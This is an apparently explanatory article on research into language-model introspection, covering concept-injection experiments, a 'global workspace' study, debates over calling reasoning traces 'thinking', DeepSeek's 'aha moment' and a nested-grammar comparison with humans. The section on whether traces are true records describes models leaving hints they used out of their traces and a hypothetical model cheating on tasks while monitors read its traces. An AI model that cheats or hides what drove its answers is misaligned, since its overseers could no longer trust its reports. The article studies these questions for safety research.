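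Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials when the pattern was added at the most effective strength, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. None of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore much more informative than a "no". In 100 injection trials and 100 control trials, it should make about 20 correct claims and 180 denials, about 80 of them false.

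In one failed trial with the pattern for "ocean", the model denied having any injected thought, then added that the ocean was calm. With "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word in the middle of a sentence about something else and then changed its answer. The changed answer doesn't count as a success, because a reader of the text would have noticed the word too. Very strong injections made the model write about the concept instead of answering the question, and the strongest produced garbled text.

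Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. The injected patterns might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, but they didn't when he asked unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this was the easiest way to start talking about bread. But it still succeeded in 18 per cent of trials when he invited it to discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing. The preparation did matter. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

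Even a successful answer usually contains claims that nobody has checked. For example, Opus 4.1 described injected concepts as "overly intense" and compared one to a light coming on in a dark room. The experiment supports the claims that the model detected a concept and named it correctly, but the rest of the description may be the sort of thing people write about a sudden thought.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked the model whether it had meant to say that, it usually answered that the word was an accident. If he first added the pattern for "bread" to the activations for the original sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern only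 after the word had no such effect.

Unlike most participants in the photograph study, the model usually disowned a word it had not chosen. It accepted the word more often after Lindsey altered the activations from which it could have inferred its earlier intention. This suggests its answer depends partly on those activations and not only on how well "bread" fits the sentence. The effect was strongest at a different layer from the one that worked best for injected thoughts, so a model may have several narrow abilities of this kind rather than a general ability to detect its own states.

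### Noticing something unusual

Singh and colleagues question what the model detects in the main experiment. They accept that the model can't get the answer from the prompt, because the injected pattern isn't in it. But "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that could recognise only unusual states would score as well as one that could recognise interference.

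To separate the two, they added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept and the researchers leave its activations unchanged. Outsiders can't modify the activations of the Claude models in Lindsey's study, so the researchers tested four models with downloadable weights. These models often reported an injection in the gaslight trials, even after being told to distinguish the two kinds of influence.

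This is good evidence that the four models do not recognise tampering as such, but weaker evidence that they notice nothing about themselves. A model could notice a change in itself and be wrong about the cause, just as a woman whose drink has been drugged may notice that she is dizzy and blame the heat.

Singh and colleagues' second argument applies even when a model correctly reports an unusual state. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size would detect strong injections reliably, through a direct causal path, but it would no more represent its own state than a smoke alarm does. They therefore require what they call second-order computation, in which a model represents something about its own representations. They concede that even passing their gaslight test would not prove this, and they also want evidence about the model's internal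 organisation.

A related worry is that the injection might cause the report directly, rather than by causing the state that the report describes. This worry applies especially to naming the concept, because adding a pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway. Lindsey agrees that it is unsurprising if the model names the concept once it has claimed to detect one. Lederman and Mahowald go further and argue that models detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept. The claim to have detected something is therefore what most needs explaining.

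Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learned to report labels that researchers had computed from its activations. Ji-An and colleagues, for example, sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in the model, then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones, which it did well above chance. But when the labels came from the main pattern of variation in the activations, simple classifiers that saw only the initial numbers representing the words did as well or better. In another version, the labels followed whether a sentence described something immoral. When Singh and colleagues made the labels independent of meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. An outsider who had read the sentences could have done as well, so these results are not evidence of introspection.

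### The circuit behind "yes" and "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates the route by looking inside models with downloadable weights, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. Its researchers injected 500 concepts and again found moderate detection with no false alarms. This also held when the instructions penalised the model for mentioning any concept, so the model wasn't claiming to detect a thought just as an excuse to talk about the concept.

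The simplest direct route, a single direction in the activations that pushes the answer towards "yes", doesn't fully explain detection. Such a direction would make the model seem to detect concepts whose patterns happen to point that way. The researchers took the direction that best separated easily detected concepts from the others and swapped values along it between the two groups. This lowered the detection rate for the easily detected concepts from 66 to 39 per cent. Swapping the rest of the pattern instead lowered it to 44 per cent, but would have made no difference if the direction explained everything. For about a quarter of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tried, a push from the first concept towards the second and the opposite push both led to detection. A single direction that favours "yes" can't explain this, since moving the opposite way along it should favour "no".

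The researchers instead describe a two-stage circuit. Soon after the injection, features they call evidence carriers respond to disturbances, and different carriers respond to different concepts. The carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers that would otherwise promote the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in still later layers. A sentence such as "I detect a thought about bread" can therefore come from two processes, one of which may fail when the other succeeds, although it reads like a single observation.

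This counts against the suspicion that injections only push the model towards "yes". It doesn't settle the dispute with Singh and colleagues, because a circuit that collects evidence of disturbance could be the kind of anomaly detector they describe. They cite the work as a first step towards the evidence they want.

The circuit also helps explain why models so often wrongly deny detecting an injection. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.1 per cent without an injection and 10 per cent with one. Software that always picks the most probable token would output "no" both times, even though the injection made "yes" a hundred times more likely. A researcher who reads only the answers would miss this change in the model's probabilities.

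Training can hide a signal in this way. Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, and the same training may teach them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Adding a small learned adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of its training, without increasing false alarms. Much of the information was evidently present in the unmodified model even when it answered "no".

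Yet training a model to be an assistant also seems to create the ability. Gemma's base model claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse responses, not after training on good responses alone. The responses didn't have to be about introspection, because training on any one of the available subjects produced the ability to some extent. Researchers don't yet know what ordinary purpose the circuit serves.

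### Representations a model can put into words

In injection experiments, researchers start by adding a concept to the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic instead studied which of a model's own representations it could put into words, working mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a pattern of activations makes a model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer *ℓ*, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations there would change the activations in the final layer, and averaged the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

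*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*)

Multiplying the activations in layer *ℓ* by *J*(*ℓ*) predicts their usual effect on the final layer. The model's last step then turns this prediction into a score for every token. Averaging over many contexts matters because a pattern might favour a word in one text by accident. It leaves the words that the pattern tends to favour across contexts, even if the model doesn't write them in this one. The researchers call the part of the activations that consists of a few such word patterns the J-space. It accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer.

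When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. Swapping the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". These results show little more than that the lens works, since it is designed to find patterns that lead to words. A better test split the full pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the much larger remainder.

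The researchers then repeated the second exchange while holding the relevant J-space values fixed, and its effect disappeared. This kind of test addresses the worry about direct routes, because if holding a state fixed removes the effect on the report, the effect must have passed through that state.

The same representations also mattered for reasoning that the model does not write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

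Other information guides the output without passing through the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In a similar experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right length without any number appearing in the lens. Numbers appeared once the researchers asked how long a line was.

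This is more exact than saying that models can or can't introspect. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the lens in order before the answer, 49. People doing mental arithmetic can likewise report their intermediate results but not how they recalled a simple sum. The two paths behind 36 + 59 may be a similar case, where the model can report the result but not the method. Nobody has shown this for 36 + 59, and the evidence on the two calculations comes from different models.

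When the researchers injected nothing but began the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, the most probable thought was "elephant". The claim of an injection would have been false, but the word was not an arbitrary invention at the moment of answering, because it had already appeared in the lens while the model was processing the question. When the researchers added a different concept's pattern to the question, the model named that concept in most trials. Because they had begun the answer themselves, this tests whether the model can name a concept, not whether it detects one.

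The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", a term for instructions hidden in a text, appears as two separate words. The researchers can't make sense of some of its lists or predict which tasks will use the J-space. Their account of which processes are "automatic" comes partly from seeing which ones still work without the J-space.

### What "global workspace" means here

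The study's title comes from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our awareness, such as those that recognise faces or keep us upright. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available to all these processes, and people can then report it, reason about it and use it for new purposes.

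Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space performs several of the same functions. They don't claim that a language model has the architecture the theory proposes for the brain, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, examine the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their essay is part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for which Anthropic invited several experts. The table sets out the main points.

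| | The theory's account of the brain | Findings in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Typically three or four items | About 25 active word patterns, which may express about six ideas |
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-nothing, with competition for space | Ambiguous words settle sharply on one meaning; evidence of competition is limited |
| Sharing | Loops between distant areas keep information active | Information passes once through the layers; the model can extend the process only by writing tokens |
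| Physical basis | Neurons with long connections, concentrated in certain areas | Patterns spread over the same units that carry everything else |

In the ambiguity test, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the initial numbers for two countries' names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they matched one country or the other and switched abruptly at some point in the mixture. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for such evidence, and Gurnee and colleagues added some after reading the two neuroscientists' first draft. Dehaene and Naccache still think all-or-nothing entry has not been fully demonstrated.

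A human-like result may also have a simpler cause. People who try not to think of a white bear think of one more often than people given no instruction. Similarly, when the researchers told a model to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often than with no instruction, though less often than when they told the model to think about it. But mentioning the concept could have almost as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. The result may therefore reflect the word's presence in the prompt, and it doesn't by itself show that the model struggled to suppress a thought.

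For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, so nothing in principle prevents a machine from being conscious. But they advise caution about Claude, because it lacks a body and a lasting memory of events and differs from people in its sense of self. Anyone who thinks experience requires more than making information widely available will find much less evidence of consciousness in the J-space. The study can show which information a model has available, but it can't settle which view of consciousness is right.

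In one of its experiments, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest word patterns in part of the J-space while Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 described their own stream of consciousness. The models still wrote fluently, but in a mechanical style with far less language about sensation and feeling. Their descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone who had been silent for years changed in the same way, and read more like a log of events. The suppressed patterns therefore help a model write about experience in general, including an imaginary person's, so the change in its account of itself is no special evidence that it has experiences.

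## Calling a model's intermediate text "thinking"

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it did the sum only after it had given the answer. Many newer models write a long text before they answer, which products often label "thinking". Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Because the trace comes first, it could help the model reach the answer, which a later explanation can't do.

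People who call a model's intermediate text "thinking" may mean that writing it helps the model answer correctly, that it accurately records how the model reached its answer, or that it resembles human thought. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, the figures someone writes down during long division help her finish it, but they are a poor record of how she recalled each product.

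### How a reasoning trace arises

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to write traces. The company started with a base model and put each question into a template stating that the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, so the word "thinks" was in the prompt before the model had written anything.

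Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so it can work for longer than a single pass through its layers allows. Once a model multiplying 17 by 45 has written "7 × 45 = 315", it can use the 315 in later steps without recalculating it.

The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reply had the required format. Nobody scored the steps. The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares several attempts at the same question. In its usual form, an attempt with reward *r* gets the score

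*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has a normalized score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. It therefore reinforces a mistaken step in a right attempt as much as the step that corrected it.

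During this training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its replies grew much longer. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model, with thousands of examples of a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process", so some of the human tone in R1's traces is deliberate.

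### The case against the word

In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to say "intermediate tokens" instead of "reasoning traces" or "thinking traces". They accept that producing these tokens improves performance, but deny that an ordinary reader can rely on what the tokens appear to mean.

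If the reward used in training doesn't depend on a model's intermediate steps, it doesn't favour valid steps over invalid ones that happen to precede a right answer. This doesn't prove that the steps are invalid, since valid steps may lead to right answers more often, but it removes one reason for assuming that they are sound.

Critics also distrust familiar phrases such as "hmm" and "wait a minute" in these traces. The human writing in the training data contains the same phrases, and a model can reproduce them without the purpose they serve for people. Freire and colleagues use "linguistic pareidolia" for the general tendency to see a mind in human-sounding text, much as people see faces in clouds. Kambhampati and colleagues go further, arguing that a person says "aha" when her inner state suddenly changes, whereas a model has no such state and its next step differs from the last only because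 the text is one token longer.

A language model computes everything from the text so far, but the activations it computes are still an internal state, and they may change sharply when, for example, a new line contradicts an earlier one. Researchers could measure whether this happens when the model writes "aha".

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that making traces readable can make models worse. They point out that R1-Zero lost accuracy when DeepSeek retrained it on readable examples. DeepSeek's figures show a clear drop at one stage, when the AIME score fell from 77.9 to 59.0 per cent, which the company blames on the small number of examples. After further training, the finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent, but it still trailed R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, with 78.8 per cent against 88.1. In their own experiments, Kambhampati and colleagues found that R1's long, meandering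 traces were the best material for training a smaller model, although people found them the hardest to interpret.

They also object to treating a long trace as a sign of hard thinking. A small model they trained on complicated mazes often failed on an empty grid, where no search is needed, and in many cases kept writing until it reached its length limit. Large models may behave differently. DeepSeek reports that R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks, though it sometimes overthinks them, and de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that the length of models' traces correlates with how much thinking a problem takes people. Critics replied in the same journal that such correlations don't show that people and models reason alike.

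Kambhampati and colleagues' last argument is about how traces affect users. In an experiment, people who could not check the answers themselves were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they saw a trace or a summary of one. This is a good reason to be careful about displaying traces under the heading "thinking", whatever the text does for the model. The researchers would rather have people or programs verify the answer itself.

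### Mazes solved with the wrong working

Much of their evidence comes from an experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) that tests whether a trace has to be about the problem to help. R1's traces are pages of loose English that nobody can check line by line, so the researchers chose a task with exact rules, finding a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid.

A standard search algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star") supplied the traces. It repeatedly picks the most promising cell *n*, the one with the lowest value of

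*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal in rows plus columns, ignoring walls. A cell 5 steps from the start that lies 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal has a value of 5 + 7 = 12. The trace lists each cell as the algorithm adds it to the candidates or finishes with it, and a simple program can check every entry.

The researchers trained three small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. The first saw only mazes and correct paths. The second also saw the correct search trace for each maze. The third saw shuffled traces, so each maze came with the trace from a different maze, followed by its own correct path. The researchers later repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model about twenty times as large, using 50,000 mazes and traces written in English.

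The table shows the percentage of test mazes solved. All these models were trained on one type of maze. This training didn't include the other two types, which have long corridors or open caves.

| Training | Small model: same type | Small: corridors | Small: caves | Qwen3-8B: same type | Qwen3-8B: corridors | Qwen3-8B: caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
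| Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Shuffled traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Small models trained on shuffled traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and both did far better than models trained without traces. At test time, the model trained on shuffled traces wrote out a search of a different maze, then gave the right path for the one it was given. None of its traces was valid, so whatever it gained from them did not come from following the steps.

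The small models trained on correct traces also produced some invalid traces before correct answers. On the type of maze it was trained on, the model in the table did so for only 2.3 per cent of the mazes it solved. In a separate test on problems longer than those a model had trained on, the figure was 48.2 per cent for the longest group. Rewarding correct answers in models trained on another type of maze raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. This directly supports the argument that such training doesn't keep the steps valid.

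The results for Qwen3-8B are different, because shuffled traces gave hardly any benefit over no traces. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent with the others, because training on shuffled traces raised accuracy from 1.3 to 98.0 per cent on the familiar type of maze. But training on paths alone, without traces, raised it to 99.7 per cent, and shuffled traces did worse than no traces on four of the five types of maze they tested. Correct traces helped a great deal in the mazes with long corridors. The researchers suspect that Qwen's earlier training had included mazes, which would make this a poor test either way.

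The maze experiment also differs from models like R1 in that the experimenters decided what the traces would contain, whereas R1-Zero's traces developed by trial and error, and wording that made later steps more accurate was more likely to be kept. The experiment proves that a trace can help without being about the problem, but it doesn't establish whether the traces of large models help in the same way.

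Some results from larger models do point in that direction. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which a model improved substantially after training on traces full of wrong calculations. Their own group found that models trained to answer questions did better with incorrect traces than with correct ones. But both results concern what a model learns from traces during training, not what the text does while the model is answering.

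To find out whether the trace affects the answer, researchers have to change it in progress. Akgül and colleagues did this by swapping tokens and found that a few well-chosen ones can raise accuracy. Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied whole sentences and found that some of them causally affect the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues do not dispute such work, because they object only to what readers take from the text. A sentence can influence a model's answer by some means other than the meaning a person sees in it. Still, the trace in these models is evidently more than filler, and its particular words matter.

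### Whether the trace is a true record

Checking a trace against the model's behaviour requires access to the trace. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the original text and offer at most a summary. The difference is visible in *AhaPro*, for which Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the same picture puzzles. The text they could record averaged 154 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.5 and 19,205 for Kimi K3. Text labelled "thinking" may therefore be a short summary of a trace, and the summary may contain errors of its own.

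Even a complete trace may omit something that affected the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested for this by checking whether models mention hints they have used, and found that they do not always do so. The reasoning is similar to that of the stocking study. Suppose a model picks option C on 10 of 100 questions, and on 60 once the researchers add a hint pointing to C. The hint then accounts for about 50 of the answers. If the model mentions the hint in only 20 traces, at least 30 traces omit something that decided the answer.

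An omission of this kind shows that the trace is incomplete, but the written calculation may still have helped produce the answer, even if a hint determined which answer the model favoured.

Reasoning traces can be worth reading even when they are incomplete. Korbak and colleagues (2025) describe readable traces as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety, and people reading them have already caught models misbehaving. This is the best argument for taking the content of traces seriously, and it doesn't require every trace to be accurate. Suppose a model cheats in 10 of 1,000 tasks, its plan to cheat appears in 6 of those 10 traces, and 5 of the other 990 traces look suspicious by accident. A suspicious trace then raises the probability of cheating from 1 per cent to 55 per cent (6 of 11), while a clean trace lowers it only to 0.4 per cent (4 of 989). The traces would therefore be useful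 for detecting cheating, but a clean trace would give almost no added assurance that the model had behaved well.

Kambhampati and colleagues reply that it is unwise to rely on traces for safety until someone shows that they correspond to the model's internal computation, and that using the word "fragile" concedes much of their case. They would have a third party check the solutions. That works well for a maze, where a program can confirm the path, but less well when no such program exists or when the problem lies in how the model got its result. A developer can both monitor traces and check solutions.

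### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

The claim that traces resemble human thought owes much to one passage in DeepSeek's report. An intermediate version of R1-Zero was trying to find the sum of the real solutions of this equation, for *a* > 1:

√(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*

The model squared both sides of the equation, rearranged and squared again, which gave *x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + (*a*² − *a*) = 0. After some more text it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The DeepSeek researchers present this as a sign that the model had taught itself to reconsider, and write that it "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone".

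Psychologists use "insight" for an abrupt restructuring of a problem that makes it solvable. The classic case is Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, which stacked boxes to reach bananas. The equation above allows an insight of this kind. It is of the fourth degree in *x*, but only a quadratic in *a*:

*a*² − (2*x*² + 1)*a* + (*x*⁴ − *x*) = 0

Someone who sees this can solve for *a* and get *x*² + *x* + 1 or *x*² − *x*. Only the first fits the original equation, and it gives the single solution *x* = (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2. In the published excerpt, the model instead starts over and squares both sides again. Starting over is sensible when stuck, but the excerpt ends without a new idea or an answer, so it doesn't show an insight.

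DeepSeek also uses "aha moment" for a sudden increase, during training, in how often the model wrote "wait" while reflecting. A change in word frequency across many training rounds is a different kind of event from a realisation in the middle of one problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that the model is reconsidering earlier text, but these words don't show whether the reconsidering helps.

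D'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million traces, most of them from a small Qwen model at various stages of training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a shift in strategy. Shifts appeared in about 6 per cent of traces overall. For the small Qwen model, 2.6 per cent of traces with a shift led to a correct answer, compared with 16.4 per cent of traces without one.

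That comparison makes shifts look worse than they are. More than four-fifths of the small model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without them. In mathematics, it solved 14 per cent of problems when it shifted and 33 per cent when it didn't. In crosswords, it did better with shifts, at 20 per cent against 10, though this difference was not reliable once the researchers compared attempts at the same clue. Comparing attempts at the same mathematics problem cut the gap there from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because shifts may be more likely when an attempt is already going badly.

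D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, but those results are hard to use. The paper gives the share of R1's traces with a shift as at most 0.25 per cent in one place and 4.96 per cent in another. R1 also solved only about half of the mathematics problems in this study, against the 97.3 per cent that DeepSeek reports for the same test, so the set-up can't have suited it.

Their other experiment avoids the problem of the plumber. The researchers had the small Qwen model answer every question, then asked again with an added sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. In crosswords, corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out. So a prompt to reconsider can be useful, at least in mathematics. Repeating the test with a neutral sentence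 in place of the "Wait" sentence would help to show how much of the gain came from the meaning of the words and how much from trying again.

*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes the spontaneous passages more favourably. Models that produce them use more human-sounding language on harder problems, and the passages appear alongside expressions of uncertainty. These models are also less likely to get stuck in repetition on complex problems. A "wait" might therefore help a model stop repeating itself, even if no new idea comes with it.

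The newest of these studies, *AhaPro*, tracks the candidate answers within each trace. Its 400 puzzles are rebuses, which use pictures or the arrangement of characters to represent a word or phrase, and solving one often does require seeing something in a new way. Qwen 3.8 Max did best at correcting itself. Among 100 of its traces with both a first and a final answer, about 50 began with a wrong answer. The model corrected about 11 of these and changed about 3 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 8. The other models corrected between 3 and 16 per cent of their wrong first answers. Revision made all eleven models at least slightly more accurate overall.

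Guo, Qin and colleagues also found that models often reached a better interpretation and then dropped it, as Doubao 2.1 Pro did in 653 of 1,084 cases. People don't normally use "aha" for a sudden realisation that usually makes no difference to what follows, although they too can talk themselves out of good ideas. Other language models labelled the traces, and two of them disagreed on about one trace in ten over whether it contained a substantial revision. The figures for the GPT and Claude models are even less informative because their visible traces were so short.

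In an exploratory experiment, researchers deleted the earlier part of a trace after the model had identified a conflict. The model then kept its wrong answer less often, but reached the right one only slightly more often. This is further evidence that the text affects what comes next, in this case by making a mistake more likely to persist. The effect looks like a person's reluctance to give up a first idea, but a researcher can delete the first idea from the trace and let the model continue without it, which nobody can do with a person's memory.

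If an "aha" marks a sudden restructuring, as in human insight, the model's chance of reaching the right answer should stay low until just before the word and then jump. None of these studies tested this directly. Researchers could do so by stopping a trace at many points, letting the model continue a hundred times from each, and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If the success rate climbs steadily over the lines before the "aha", the model was making gradual progress and the word only makes it sound sudden. If the rate is the same before and after, the word is just phrasing and doesn't mark progress.

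## When the comparison is unfair to the model: nested grammar

People can overrate a model because its trace is full of humanlike words such as "wait" and "aha." Comparing a model with people can also lead them to underrate it, as happened in a dispute over nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old."

This sentence has one clause inside another. "Keys" belongs with "are" and "man" with "holds", so the pairs nest like brackets, where the last one opened is the first one closed. Each verb has to agree with its own subject, however many nouns come between them. "Holds" is easy to get wrong because the nearest noun, "cabinets", and the main subject, "keys", are both plural.

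Clauses can be nested more deeply. In "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. The sentence is grammatical, but most people struggle to follow it. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), we rarely come across clauses nested more than three deep.

### Competence and performance

People can know the rules of their language and still stumble over a grammatical sentence. Linguists explain this with Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what speakers know about their language, and performance, which is what they do with it given limited memory and attention. Limits on memory can explain why each extra level of nesting makes a sentence harder, and why a pronoun in the innermost clause changes the difficulty. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*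 (2025) points out that a rule in people's heads against deep nesting wouldn't explain these effects.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence in a way that also fits machines. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic.

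Psychologists who study people accept that someone can succeed at a task without having the ability it is meant to test, or fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models almost always allow only for the first possibility, so they discount a model's successes but accept its failures at face value.

### Why models seemed to do worse than people

The dispute began with a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) studied networks that had learned Italian from Wikipedia. Very few of a network's 1,300 units kept track of whether a distant subject was singular or plural. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, removing two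 units was enough, on average, to reduce accuracy to chance.

The researchers therefore predicted that the network could keep track of one distant subject but not two. In the Italian equivalent of the sentence about the keys, "keys" would occupy the units and the network would lose track of "man". The prediction was correct. When the two subjects differed in number, the network chose the wrong form of the inner verb more than half the time, because it made the verb agree with the main subject.

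They then tested 61 Italian-speaking students, who looked for mistakes in 540 sentences shown at two words per second. The students did 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions, and after every sentence the screen showed whether they had answered correctly. The students also found the inner verb harder than the outer one. Even on the hardest inner verbs they stayed above chance, but only just (p = 0.028; luck alone would produce such a result about 3 times in 100).

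In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) moved on to transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They gave the beginnings of English sentences to four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and checked whether each gave a higher probability to "holds" or "hold". After "The keys that the man", the largest model was almost always right. Adding a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinets" brought all four models below chance when the three nouns were plural, singular and plural, as they are here.

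The "Unlike Humans" in the title refers to the Italian students, since the researchers tested no new people. The change from Italian to English may matter. Lakretz and colleagues had avoided English in the Italian study partly because its plural verb form is also the infinitive, which makes it far more common in text than the singular. A model that generally favours "hold" would fail on the sentence about the keys and do better on the reverse, "The key that the men near the cabinet hold". The GPT-2 models fell below chance only on the first pattern.

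### The same test with a few examples

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the students had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the start of a sentence. Someone who found the words "The keys that the man near the cabinets" on a scrap of paper wouldn't know they were a grammar test. A language model also learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so "hold" is a plausible prediction after those words, even though "holds" is correct.

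Lampinen tested two versions of DeepMind's model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. He placed either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. Lappin (2026) summarises the results in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model beat people on almost every structure. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Two examples gave them less information than the instructions gave the students, and some of the sentences were more deeply nested than any the students had seen.

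Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so these results don't show that GPT-2 would have passed with the same help. But the same models did better with eight examples than with two, so preparation does affect the score. The examples don't change a model's weights, and two sentences give it very little to learn nested agreement from, so most of the ability must have come from training.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that Lampinen also reexamined the human results and found that even trained people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. If so, the students' average partly reflects what they learned during the experiment.

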